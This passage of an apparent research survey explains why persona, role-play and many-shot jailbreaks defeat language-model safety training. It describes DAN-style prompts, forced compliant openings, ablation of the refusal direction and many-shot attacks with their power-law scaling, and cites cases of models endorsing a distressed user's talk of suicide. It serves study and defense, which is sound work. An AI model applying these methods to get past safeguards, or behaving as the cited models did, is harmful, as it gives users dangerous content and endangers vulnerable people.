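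They describe several views of what might drive the model's behavior besides the character it is playing. On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral engine and all goals belong to the characters it plays. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. On a view between these two, a simple "router" chooses which character to play and may pursue an aim that no character has. The operating system view can explain the coin result if the Assistant's traits leak into other characters. Such leakage would also explain why Yi and colleagues found models' villains too mild.

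### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, explain jailbreaks without referring to characters. They propose two ways for safety training to fail.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* calls one cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set the first two against the third. A role-play prompt such as DAN gives many instructions about how to play the character, and refusing would mean disobeying all of them. The prompt also asks for replies that start in the character's name. In ordinary text, a speech that has started usually continues, so the training to predict text also favors continuing over refusing. On this account, a model told to play a rude shopkeeper is rude because the instruction to play the part outweighs the training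 to be polite.

The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can handle situations in which it was never trained to refuse. If it was trained to be polite only in conversations between a user and an assistant, that politeness may not carry over to a scene in a shop.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompting methods on 32 harmful requests and included controls for some of the methods. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests when it had to open its reply with an enthusiastic sentence, and 6% when it had to open with a plain greeting. It answered 25% under rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. These results support the competing objectives explanation, although 22% and 6% are only seven requests and two.

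The most effective role-play prompt in the test worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 but on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude refused even a harmless question when it came inside such a prompt. But at least one other method succeeded for each of the 32 requests. The training had covered little beyond role-play, as mismatched generalization predicts.

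These models are now outdated, but Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train for, whatever the model's size. Mismatched generalization could get worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of prompt that safety training never covered. When the researchers wrote the requests in a standard text encoding, GPT-3.5 mostly could not understand them, while GPT-4 understood and answered about a third.

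Newer tests have found the same kind of gap. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined two safety-tuned versions of a reasoning model with 7 billion weights. Both were 100% safe when the context stated the harmful request outright, but less reliable when they had to piece it together from scattered fragments. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combined techniques that a model resisted individually, and attributed the combinations' success to mismatched generalization. That evidence is weaker, because combining techniques also puts more pressure on the model to comply, so competing objectives could explain the success too. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) said the reasons for these failures were still not well enough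 understood.

### Shallow safety training

The last explanation is that safety training may mainly affect the start of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. They then started base models' replies with a refusal phrase and let the models continue. With an apologetic opening, the harmful-response rate of the Llama 2 base model fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and that of Google's Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. Because a base model already continues a refusal once it has begun, safety training can make a model look safe by changing only how its replies begin.

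The probability of a whole harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product of two factors:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here *h*<sub>1</sub> is the first token and *h*<sub>>1</sub> is everything after it. Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking the first factor alone. The second factor can stay close to 1, so if anything gets the model past the opening, the rest follows. The shopkeeper gets past it by starting with a grunt instead of the polite opening. Qi and colleagues compared the trained models with their base models token by token and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment.

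*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training would produce this. In supervised fine-tuning, the correction to a token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.02, the correction is 0.98. Once the refusal is under way, the base model can predict the rest, and a word with a probability of 0.95 gets a correction of only 0.05. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that RLHF and DPO also concentrate the training signal in early tokens. The effect is probably milder than Lyu and colleagues' theorem suggests. The theorem assumes later tokens are almost certain, but the probabilities they measured were closer to 0.5, which leaves a substantial correction.

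The first few words of a reply don't fully determine whether the model refuses. Lyu and colleagues showed that a short harmful passage inserted into a long refusal can turn the rest of the reply harmful. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, forced small open models to open their replies compliantly, which cut refusals in one of them from 100% to 3%. Restoring an internal signal of harm at the very start of the reply raised refusals to only 9%, while restoring it over the first half of a short opening stretch raised them to 42%, as much as restoring it over the whole stretch. So the decision to refuse seems to depend on an early run of words.

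Shallow alignment is at least partly fixable. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After a forced harmful opening of five tokens, the original model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the fine-tuned model. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that training on structured reasoning also affected later parts of replies than the developers' own post-training did. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallow alignment as an established property of current models, and proposes having them write an explicit assessment of the request before they answer.

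### Telling the explanations apart

Since all of these accounts predict a rude shopkeeper, telling them apart takes variations on the prompt.

| Variation | Simulation predicts | A rival account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the shopkeeper as rude without ordering rudeness | Just as rude | Less rude, because there is less of an order to obey (competing objectives) |
| Ask about something the prompt left out, such as refunds | Unhelpful about refunds too | Rude in tone, but fair about refunds (competing objectives) |
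| Keep the shop but make the shopkeeper polite | As polite as the Assistant | Less polite than the Assistant (mismatched generalization) |
| Force the reply to start with a courteous sentence | Soon rude again | Courteous to the end (shallow alignment) |

Persona experiments have tested conditions close to some of these variations. Li and colleagues' careless persona supports the simulation explanation, because it led to unsafe answers without any instruction to break rules. This evidence isn't decisive, since a system prompt that describes a personality still instructs the model to adopt it. Their calm authority persona is harder for simulation to explain, because few people would have predicted its unsafe answers from such an agreeable description, even though authorities are used to answering questions.

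The "normal person" persona in Deshpande and colleagues' study resembles the polite shopkeeper. GPT-3.5 was more willing to answer when given this persona. Mismatched generalization could explain this, and so could simulation, because normal people don't decline requests the way chatbots do.

The most direct test of role-play is by Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They split each of four role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and task instructions, and tried all eight combinations on models from three families. The effect of each part depended on which others were present, and a part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with others. No explanation based on a single part fits these results. If the character alone changed the model's behavior, the persona should have mattered most, and if obedience alone did,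 the instructions should have.

They also found that when role-play succeeded, the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them. That distinction weakened only where the answer begins. This rules out the simplest version of mismatched generalization, in which the models fail to recognize harm in an unfamiliar setting. A subtler version remains possible, in which safety training never taught the models to act on their recognition of harm during role-play. The weakening at the start of the answer fits the shallow account well.

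In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training models on a safe character. They invented a kind, honest person and fine-tuned models on that person's answers to questionnaires about personality and values, along with a small number of refusals. These models generally resisted forced openings and unfamiliar types of jailbreak better than models given standard refusal training, and they refused fewer harmless requests. If a model simulates a character, that character's values should carry over to new situations in this way. But the refusals in the training data may explain part of the improvement.

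The accounts are largely compatible. Marks and colleagues explain forced openings by simulation, since a reply that starts compliantly is evidence that the speaker is complying. Kwon found that a compliant opening has a similar effect on base models, which have no safety training to overcome. On this reading, the first words of a reply matter because they help establish who is speaking. Simulation then explains which character the model continues as, and shallow safety training explains why so little prevents it from doing so. Competing objectives still seem necessary to explain why explicit orders add to the effect of a character description.

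### Is the model only acting?

One might object that safety training hasn't failed when a model plays a part, because the model can write a villain's threats without losing that training, just as a novelist can write a murderer's lines without becoming violent.

A villain's speech written on request is poor evidence that the model has acquired a villain's disposition. The Assistant returns when the persona prompt is removed, and in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' long conversations, much of its caution returned while the prompt was still in place. Marks and colleagues draw a similar distinction for training. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. Their example of requested insecure code shows that models can generalize in the same way.

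The usual reply is that some content is equally usable whichever character delivers it. A fictional poisoner's threat endangers nobody, but a correct recipe for the poison still works when the poisoner recites it. The same is true of working malware, or of disinformation that a user can copy out of the story and post. Refusal training is meant to keep such content from users, so it has failed if they get it through a story.

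A model can play a dangerous character without giving real instructions, just as a film about a bomb maker can use a prop bomb. It can write a menacing chemist whose chemistry is vague or wrong, and we would expect it to do so if the Assistant were still in control behind the character. When the model supplies accurate instructions instead, the suppressed behavior has returned, because the caution that would have stopped the Assistant has had no effect, even if it is intact in the weights.

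Some of a model's caution can persist when it isn't playing the Assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document on making anthrax, with no conversation or Assistant in it, the model changed the subject every time. So for the most dangerous material, developers can make refusal largely independent of which character the model is playing.

The objection applies more strongly to how researchers count successes. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without scoring its accuracy, although they remark that the answers often looked accurate. Many of the personas in Shah and colleagues' study produced bigoted speeches, whose harm depends on the audience. The shopkeeper's rudeness, for example, is a performance if the user asked for it, but it insults a customer who thought they were talking to the shop. A harmful-response rate that counts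 these speeches together with working instructions for causing harm overstates how much dangerous help a persona prompt provides.

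## What persona changes look like inside the model

The experiments so far judged models mainly by what they wrote. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also read and change the numbers it computes as it writes. They can then test whether a persona prompt puts the model in a different internal state, and whether preventing that state also prevents the harmful answer.

### Activations and directions

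A language model passes text through a stack of layers (64 in Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B). For each token, every layer produces a list of thousands of numbers called an activation, which encodes the model's processing of the text up to that point. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many properties of a text, including traits of the speaker, correspond roughly to directions in this space.

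To find a direction for rudeness, researchers can have a model answer the same questions rudely and politely, average the activations for each set of answers, and subtract the polite average from the rude one. Whatever the two sets share, such as the topic, mostly cancels out.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the average activation was (5, 6) for rude answers and (2, 2) for polite ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8). An activation *h* = (1, 3) then has a rudeness reading of ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. Researchers can edit the activation to change that reading.

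| Edit | Formula | New activation | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 units of rudeness | *h* + 5*v* | (4, 7) | 8 |
| Remove the direction | *h* − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩*v* | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| Limit the reading to 2 | *h* − max(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − 2, 0)*v* | (0.4, 2.2) | 2 |

Adding a direction to a model's activations is called steering. The later layers work from the edited activation, so the reply changes too, and too strong a push makes it incoherent. Because the prompt and the weights stay the same, an edit can test whether a direction affects behavior, while a reading alone can only show a correlation. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the first two edits to check that a direction controls refusal.

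### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known result of this kind, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It found one direction in each chat model by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful prompts. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token largely disabled their refusals, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. With the direction removed, the models gave unsafe answers without further training or harmful examples in the prompt, so safety training had suppressed those answers without removing them.

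Later work supported the causal result but found more than one direction that controls refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

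The more important finding for persona prompts is that models represent harm separately from refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak stops it from refusing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS, where the directions for harm and refusal have a cosine similarity of 0.16 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). These results agree with Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that models playing a role still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

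In the same paper, adding the harm direction seemed to flip 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's judgments. In a rerun that matched the size of the pushes and added a random direction for comparison, the harm direction flipped none. A big enough push in any direction can disturb a model, so steering results without such a control deserve some suspicion. The causal claim now relies on Qwen2.5 14B, where steering flipped 33% of replies.

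### Directions for character traits

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, 2025) applied the method to character traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reuses the procedure and describes it. Given a short description of the trait, a second model writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes 40 questions and a scoring guide. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations under the two kinds. The other half of the questions are for testing.

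Researchers can use a persona vector to monitor a trait, steer it, or detect that fine-tuning has changed it. Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Because the vector already shifts the model toward the trait, the training data pushes the weights less in that direction.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested this independently on Qwen and Llama models. Fine-tuning on data that showed a bad trait raised the trait's rate from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering kept the models coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. Steering against a trait during use reduced its rate to below 6%, though coherence fell to 40% for one trait in Llama. These results don't show which method works better, because steering during use was tested only on models that hadn't been fine-tuned. Steering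 traits also changed how the models handled harmful requests, mostly for the better but not for sycophancy in Llama. This suggests that trait directions overlap with refusal. Each result comes from a single run.

Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B toward each end of the Big Five, which are ordinary personality traits, at a strength of 1. A judge scored the trait from 0 to 100, and they separately measured how often the steered model gave unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests. Without steering, the model gave unsafe answers 25.3% of the time.

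| Steered toward | Trait score before | Trait score after | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 29.1% |
| Inventive | 63.3 | 88.4 | 29.8% |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 25.9% |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 21.1% |
| Consistent | 51.1 | 69.2 | 20.5% |

Carelessness was almost absent from the trained model, and adding one vector brought it out almost completely. The effect is causal, but the unsafe rate rose by only 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues got a rise of more than 30 points by giving newer Qwen models a careless system prompt, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, a model can evidently become very careless in manner while keeping most of its refusals.

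The antagonistic trait gave conflicting results. On Qwen2.5 7B, the score for low agreeableness (the "self-interested" row) hardly moved, reaching only 20.8 even at double strength. Feng and colleagues take this as safety training resisting the trait. On Llama 3 8B, under a different test, steering toward the same end, now labeled "antagonistic", scored 4.75 out of 5. They present this as steering overcoming limits that prompts struggle with. Their own comparison doesn't support that, since steering scored 9.69 out of 10 for the two ends of agreeableness together and a single-adjective prompt scored 9.72. Llama could therefore take on the antagonistic trait, but steering was no more effective than prompting. They also define the trait mildly, as being competitive, skeptical and direct, which is far from cruel.

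The same study found roughly opposite directions for opposite traits. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which also used Qwen 2.5 7B, found that steering toward a trait and steering away from it had consistently unequal effects. Altruism and its opposite may therefore not lie on a single line, and subtracting a good trait won't necessarily produce the corresponding bad one.

### Mapping the Assistant persona

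Trait vectors each describe one quality. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mapped whole characters to find where the Assistant persona sits among them. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with Qwen's step-by-step reasoning turned off.

The researchers drew up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each with the help of Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, were chosen to bring out character. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model was fully in the role, partly in it (still calling itself an AI) or not in it at all. The researchers dropped roles with too few usable answers. For the rest, they averaged the activations separately for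 full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Four to 19 directions were enough to capture 70% of the variation among roles. The roles lined up along the main direction in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan were at one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant were at the other.

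To locate the default persona, the team collected answers to the same questions with either no system prompt or one telling the model to respond as itself. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme roles, the default was 0.03 from one end of the main direction. On the next nine directions it was much closer to the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. Personas in these models differ most in how much they resemble the Assistant.

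The team defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all fully played roles. To test whether the axis has a causal effect, they gave the models 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. The models would normally play these roles while still calling themselves an AI. Steering them away from the Assistant made them more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When asked its name, Qwen in the debugger role introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

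The axis seems to predate post-training. In the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the main direction of variation had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the one in the trained model. This evidence is slightly weakened because the base model was run on answers that the trained model had written. Steering gives better evidence: when the team steered two base models toward the Assistant and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to", the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms. The persona selection model would predict this, since it holds that post-training builds the Assistant out of characters from pretraining.

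### Which conversations move a model away

Persona drift is a gradual change in a model's character over a conversation. The term has often referred to a model losing a persona assigned by its system prompt, as in the long conversations studied by Luz de Araujo and colleagues. Lu and colleagues asked whether models also drift from the default Assistant persona when nobody has assigned a role or attempted a jailbreak.

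Three other models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code and, for the most part, with writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations about the user's emotional problems and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. The pattern was the same whichever model played the user.

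The data suggest that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, rather than on a drift that builds up turn by turn. The content of that message explained between 53 and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation brought the model close to the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, and demands that the model drop its hedging and describe its experience, moved it away. The conversations moved models away largely because users kept sending such messages.

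Individual cases show the possible harm most clearly. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily down the axis as a distressed user grew attached to it, and it endorsed the idea when the user talked of leaving the world behind. In another, Qwen called a user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such replies occur.

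A larger test measured the link between position on the axis and harmful replies. The first message put the model in one of the 275 roles and asked an innocent question, and the second made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies close to the Assistant were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Distance accounted for about 15 to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest depends on the character, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

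Coding may be less stable in real use than in these short simulations. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding sessions of up to 2,484 user turns. They copied a session at various points and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favorite programming language was. Models often named a language after real work, but tended to say they had no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 3-point scale of Assistant-like manner. The change usually appeared by the earliest point tested.

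The size of the change is uncertain, because judges from five model families disagreed on whether the average change across all sessions was positive or negative. Newer models also vary widely. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly changed. Having a favorite language is harmless, and Ding and colleagues measured only behavior. Steering a model along one internal axis didn't reproduce the change in their tests, so this may not be the same phenomenon that Lu and colleagues found. A short reminder restored the usual manner, but it included the statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which nearly dictates the answer.

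### Limiting the movement

If leaving the Assistant region causes harmful replies, keeping the model inside it should prevent them. Lu and colleagues tested this on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks from Shah and colleagues' dataset. The prompts produced harmful replies 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona.

Steering the models toward the Assistant significantly reduced harmful replies. The models rarely refused outright and usually gave harmless answers. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist recommended boycotts and reports to regulators instead of the vandalism it had suggested before.

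Constant steering pushes every reply, including those that were fine already. The team therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the model strays too far:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *v* points toward the Assistant and τ is the lowest reading allowed. If the reading is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If τ is 5 and the reading is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds two units of *v*, bringing the reading back to 5. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of readings from the role-play data, a value close to the default Assistant's average reading. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 because capping a single layer had little effect.

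Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, grade-school math and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised scores slightly. In replays of the conversations with distressed users, the capped models' replies suggested contact with other people, and Llama's replies treated the talk of suicide as a sign of serious distress.

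This is good causal evidence that persona jailbreaks work partly by moving the model away from the Assistant. Capping is less impressive as a defense, because given the original success rates, a 60% cut would still leave between 26 and 35% of these jailbreaks working. The team also chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the balance of safety and ability could be somewhat worse on new ones. They reported capping results only for Qwen and Llama. The four tests didn't include creative writing or role-play, where I expect a limit on leaving the Assistant persona to hurt performance most.

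### What a reachable direction shows

Steering can make a trained model careless, but it can't show that a careless character already existed behind the Assistant. Researchers compute a trait's direction from answers in which a prompt has already brought out the trait, and Lu and colleagues had to drop roles that a model wouldn't play. Finding a direction therefore confirms what the prompt had shown, that the model can still express the trait. Steering also shows that the trait can appear without the prompt's wording, but only because the researcher shifts the model's activations along that direction.

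A hidden character would need aims of its own that stayed the same across situations and sometimes affected behavior even when nobody was steering the model. None of these experiments tested for that. The models also showed no common alternative self when Lu and colleagues steered them away from the Assistant. Qwen tended to invent a human life, Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally. Stronger steering made them mystical and theatrical, which may simply reflect the many fantastical roles that went into the average.

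The directions are also only summaries of a representation, not a full account of the mechanism, according to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which builds a similar axis between the Assistant and other personas, notes that a push along one direction can shift the reading on an axis merely because the direction and the axis overlap. It corrects for this by measuring how far random features with the same overlap move the reading.

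Failing to find a direction for a trait is also weak evidence that the trait was removed. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audited two open models and found traits for which the standard procedure yielded no usable direction. A vector taken from a related, fine-tuned version of the model could still bring out such a trait. This suggests that the trait had not been removed, but the fine-tuned version may have newly learned the trait, and the vector may have carried over some of that learning.

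## Many-shot prompting and its power law

A many-shot prompt shows the model how to behave by placing examples before the user's real question, whereas a persona prompt describes the behavior. In 2023, researchers jailbroke models with a handful of examples. Anil and colleagues extended the method to hundreds of examples in 2024 and found that its effect grows predictably with the number of examples.

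### What the experiments found

A model without safety training wrote most of the examples. The team shuffled them and formatted them as earlier turns of a conversation, so that the model under test appeared to have answered every previous question. They then sent the invented conversation and the final question to the model as a single prompt. This required the developer's API, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites didn't let users insert invented turns.

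The study used three kinds of task. The first consisted of harmful requests in four categories, including deception and illegal goods. The second consisted of yes/no personality questions that tested for malevolent traits, mainly psychopathy. In the third, the insult task, the examples paired harmless questions, such as one about Cantonese opera, with abusive answers. The study ran all three tasks on Claude 2.0, but only the personality questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. All five models date from 2023 and are now of historical interest.

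These are the shares of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

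The automatic judge was about 98% accurate, so rates below 2% can't be distinguished from zero. Anil and colleagues report that, on Claude 2.0, the attack doesn't work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" is too strong for violent requests, most of which the model still refused at 205 examples. But the rates were still rising at the longest prompts, of nearly 70,000 tokens.

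The other two tasks took fewer examples. About eight were enough for Claude 2.0 to insult the user more than half the time, and 256 brought the rate above 90%. On the psychopathy questions, all five models nearly always gave the malevolent answer by about 128 examples.

A separate part of the team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 31% of 200 requests. The best earlier attack HarmBench's developers had tried on it reached 2%. That attack uses a second model to keep rewriting the request. Combining the examples with other jailbreaks raised the rate to around 40%. Since both groups belonged to one team and tested the same model, the repeat mainly rules out coding errors or an unlucky choice of requests.

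In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer but small model. Panickssery also worked on the original study. The model insulted users 2% of the time with no examples, 42% with four and at least 96% with 48. On three sets of harmful requests, the longest prompts (28 or 48 examples) produced inappropriate answers only 21 to 46% of the time. Insults may come back more easily because they take no special knowledge and because the questions in the insult task were harmless, so nothing in them would prompt a refusal.

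### The formula

To describe the trend, Anil and colleagues used the average negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. Calling this average *L* and the number of examples *n*, they found that it closely followed a power law:

$$L(n) = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

*C* sets how high the curve starts, since *L* equals *C* + *K* with one example. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls. *K* is the floor that the curve approaches as *n* grows. The team fitted the formula to the measurements and did not derive it from how the model works.

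If *K* is 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log L = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

The measurements therefore form a straight line with intercept log *C* and slope −α on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. If *K* is above 0, the line levels off.

As an invented example, let *K* = 0, *C* = 10 and α = 0.5. The last column of the table converts *L* back into a typical probability, *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>.

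| Examples | *L* | Typical probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.61 |

*L* halves each time the number of examples quadruples, and the probability rises from below 1% at four examples to more than a third at 100.

The formula also gives the number of examples needed to bring *L* down to a chosen level *L*\*:

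$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L^*}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With the values above, reaching *L* = 1 takes 100 examples. Doubling *C* to 20 raises that to 400, while halving α to 0.25 raises it to 10,000. If *K* were 1, *L* would stay above 1 and the typical probability would stay below 0.37, however long the prompt. The effect of safety training therefore depends heavily on which of these quantities it changes.

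At zero examples the formula breaks down, because *n*<sup>−α</sup> becomes infinite. Anil and colleagues nevertheless treat the intercept as a measure of how the model behaves with no examples. They also propose a bounded version that stays finite at zero:

$$L(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

The constant *n*<sub>c</sub> sets roughly how many examples it takes before the curve starts to fall like a power law. This version fit the personality results well even for small *n*, though the team acknowledges that it may have done so only because of the extra constant.

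For the harmful requests, *L* is computed for one exact wording of a long answer, so it stayed in the hundreds throughout. It fell by less than a third while the rate of harmful answers rose from almost zero to more than half in most categories. Predicting the success rate of such requests from a forecast of *L* therefore requires first measuring how the two are related.

Larger versions of Claude 2.0 tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same probability. The team warns that larger models might therefore be more vulnerable. For two ordinary question sets, however, it fitted an older family of models with a formula in which size changes only the floor, not the exponent, so the effect of size on the exponent probably isn't universal.

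### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues also gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 many-shot prompts from six question sets unrelated to harm, including trivia and logic puzzles. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers followed power laws too. The researchers suggest that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If so, training a model to resist many-shot jailbreaking could also weaken its in-context learning.

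The suggestion is plausible, but the shared curve is weak evidence for it because power laws occur in very different systems. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits them to models that learn from example videos. In one case, each doubling of the examples cut the error by 5.9%, an exponent of about 0.09.

### Changing the dialogue format

A developer might try to detect many-shot prompts by their long series of invented turns. Anil and colleagues tested whether the attack depends on the standard format by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". On the insult task, these changes shifted the power law's intercept but barely changed its exponent. If anything, the unusual formats made the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had covered only the standard format.

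The model also seemed to learn unfamiliar labels as it read. When the team used unrelated words as labels, the model's activations at those words came within the first few turns to resemble its activations at the real user and assistant labels.

When Ackerman and Panickssery gave Llama 3.1 8B randomly chosen labels, however, the curve became significantly flatter on all three sets of harmful requests, and the model almost never gave an inappropriate answer even at the longest prompts. They suspect the small model had trouble interpreting the labels.

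Their insult results suggest another possible reason for the disagreement. On that task, the exponent was the same with real and invented labels, as in the original study, which reported its format test only for insults. Format may therefore affect the exponent for harmful requests but not for insults. The effect on overall success still differed, since the invented labels cut Llama's rate of insults from at least 96% to between 54 and 73%, depending on the judge.

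### Why the curve might have this shape

Anil and colleagues offer two simplified models of how a power law could arise. Both involve attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones in a language model. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, which lets the language model continue a repeated pattern.

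In one of these models, each example leaves a summary of itself, a vector *v*<sub>i</sub>, at its last token. A single attention head averages the *n* summaries and passes the result to the final question:

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

The rest of the network then answers using the question and *h*<sub>n</sub>. Because the examples are a random selection, their summaries scatter around some mean *v*, and the average *h*<sub>n</sub> misses *v* by an amount that shrinks like 1/√*n*. Let *f* be the probability of a harmful answer as a function of *h*<sub>n</sub>. Errors in opposite directions cancel on average, so the largest remaining effect on *f* comes from the square of the error, which shrinks like 1/*n*:

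$$\mathbb{E}[f(h_n)] \approx f(v) + \frac{c}{n}$$

Here *c* is a constant. The probability therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1, and so does *L* if the probability's limit isn't zero.

The other model is based on the fact that an attention head always gives some of its attention to a marker at the beginning of the text. As the number of examples *n* grows, the marker's share falls roughly as 1/*n*, which again gives an exponent of 1.

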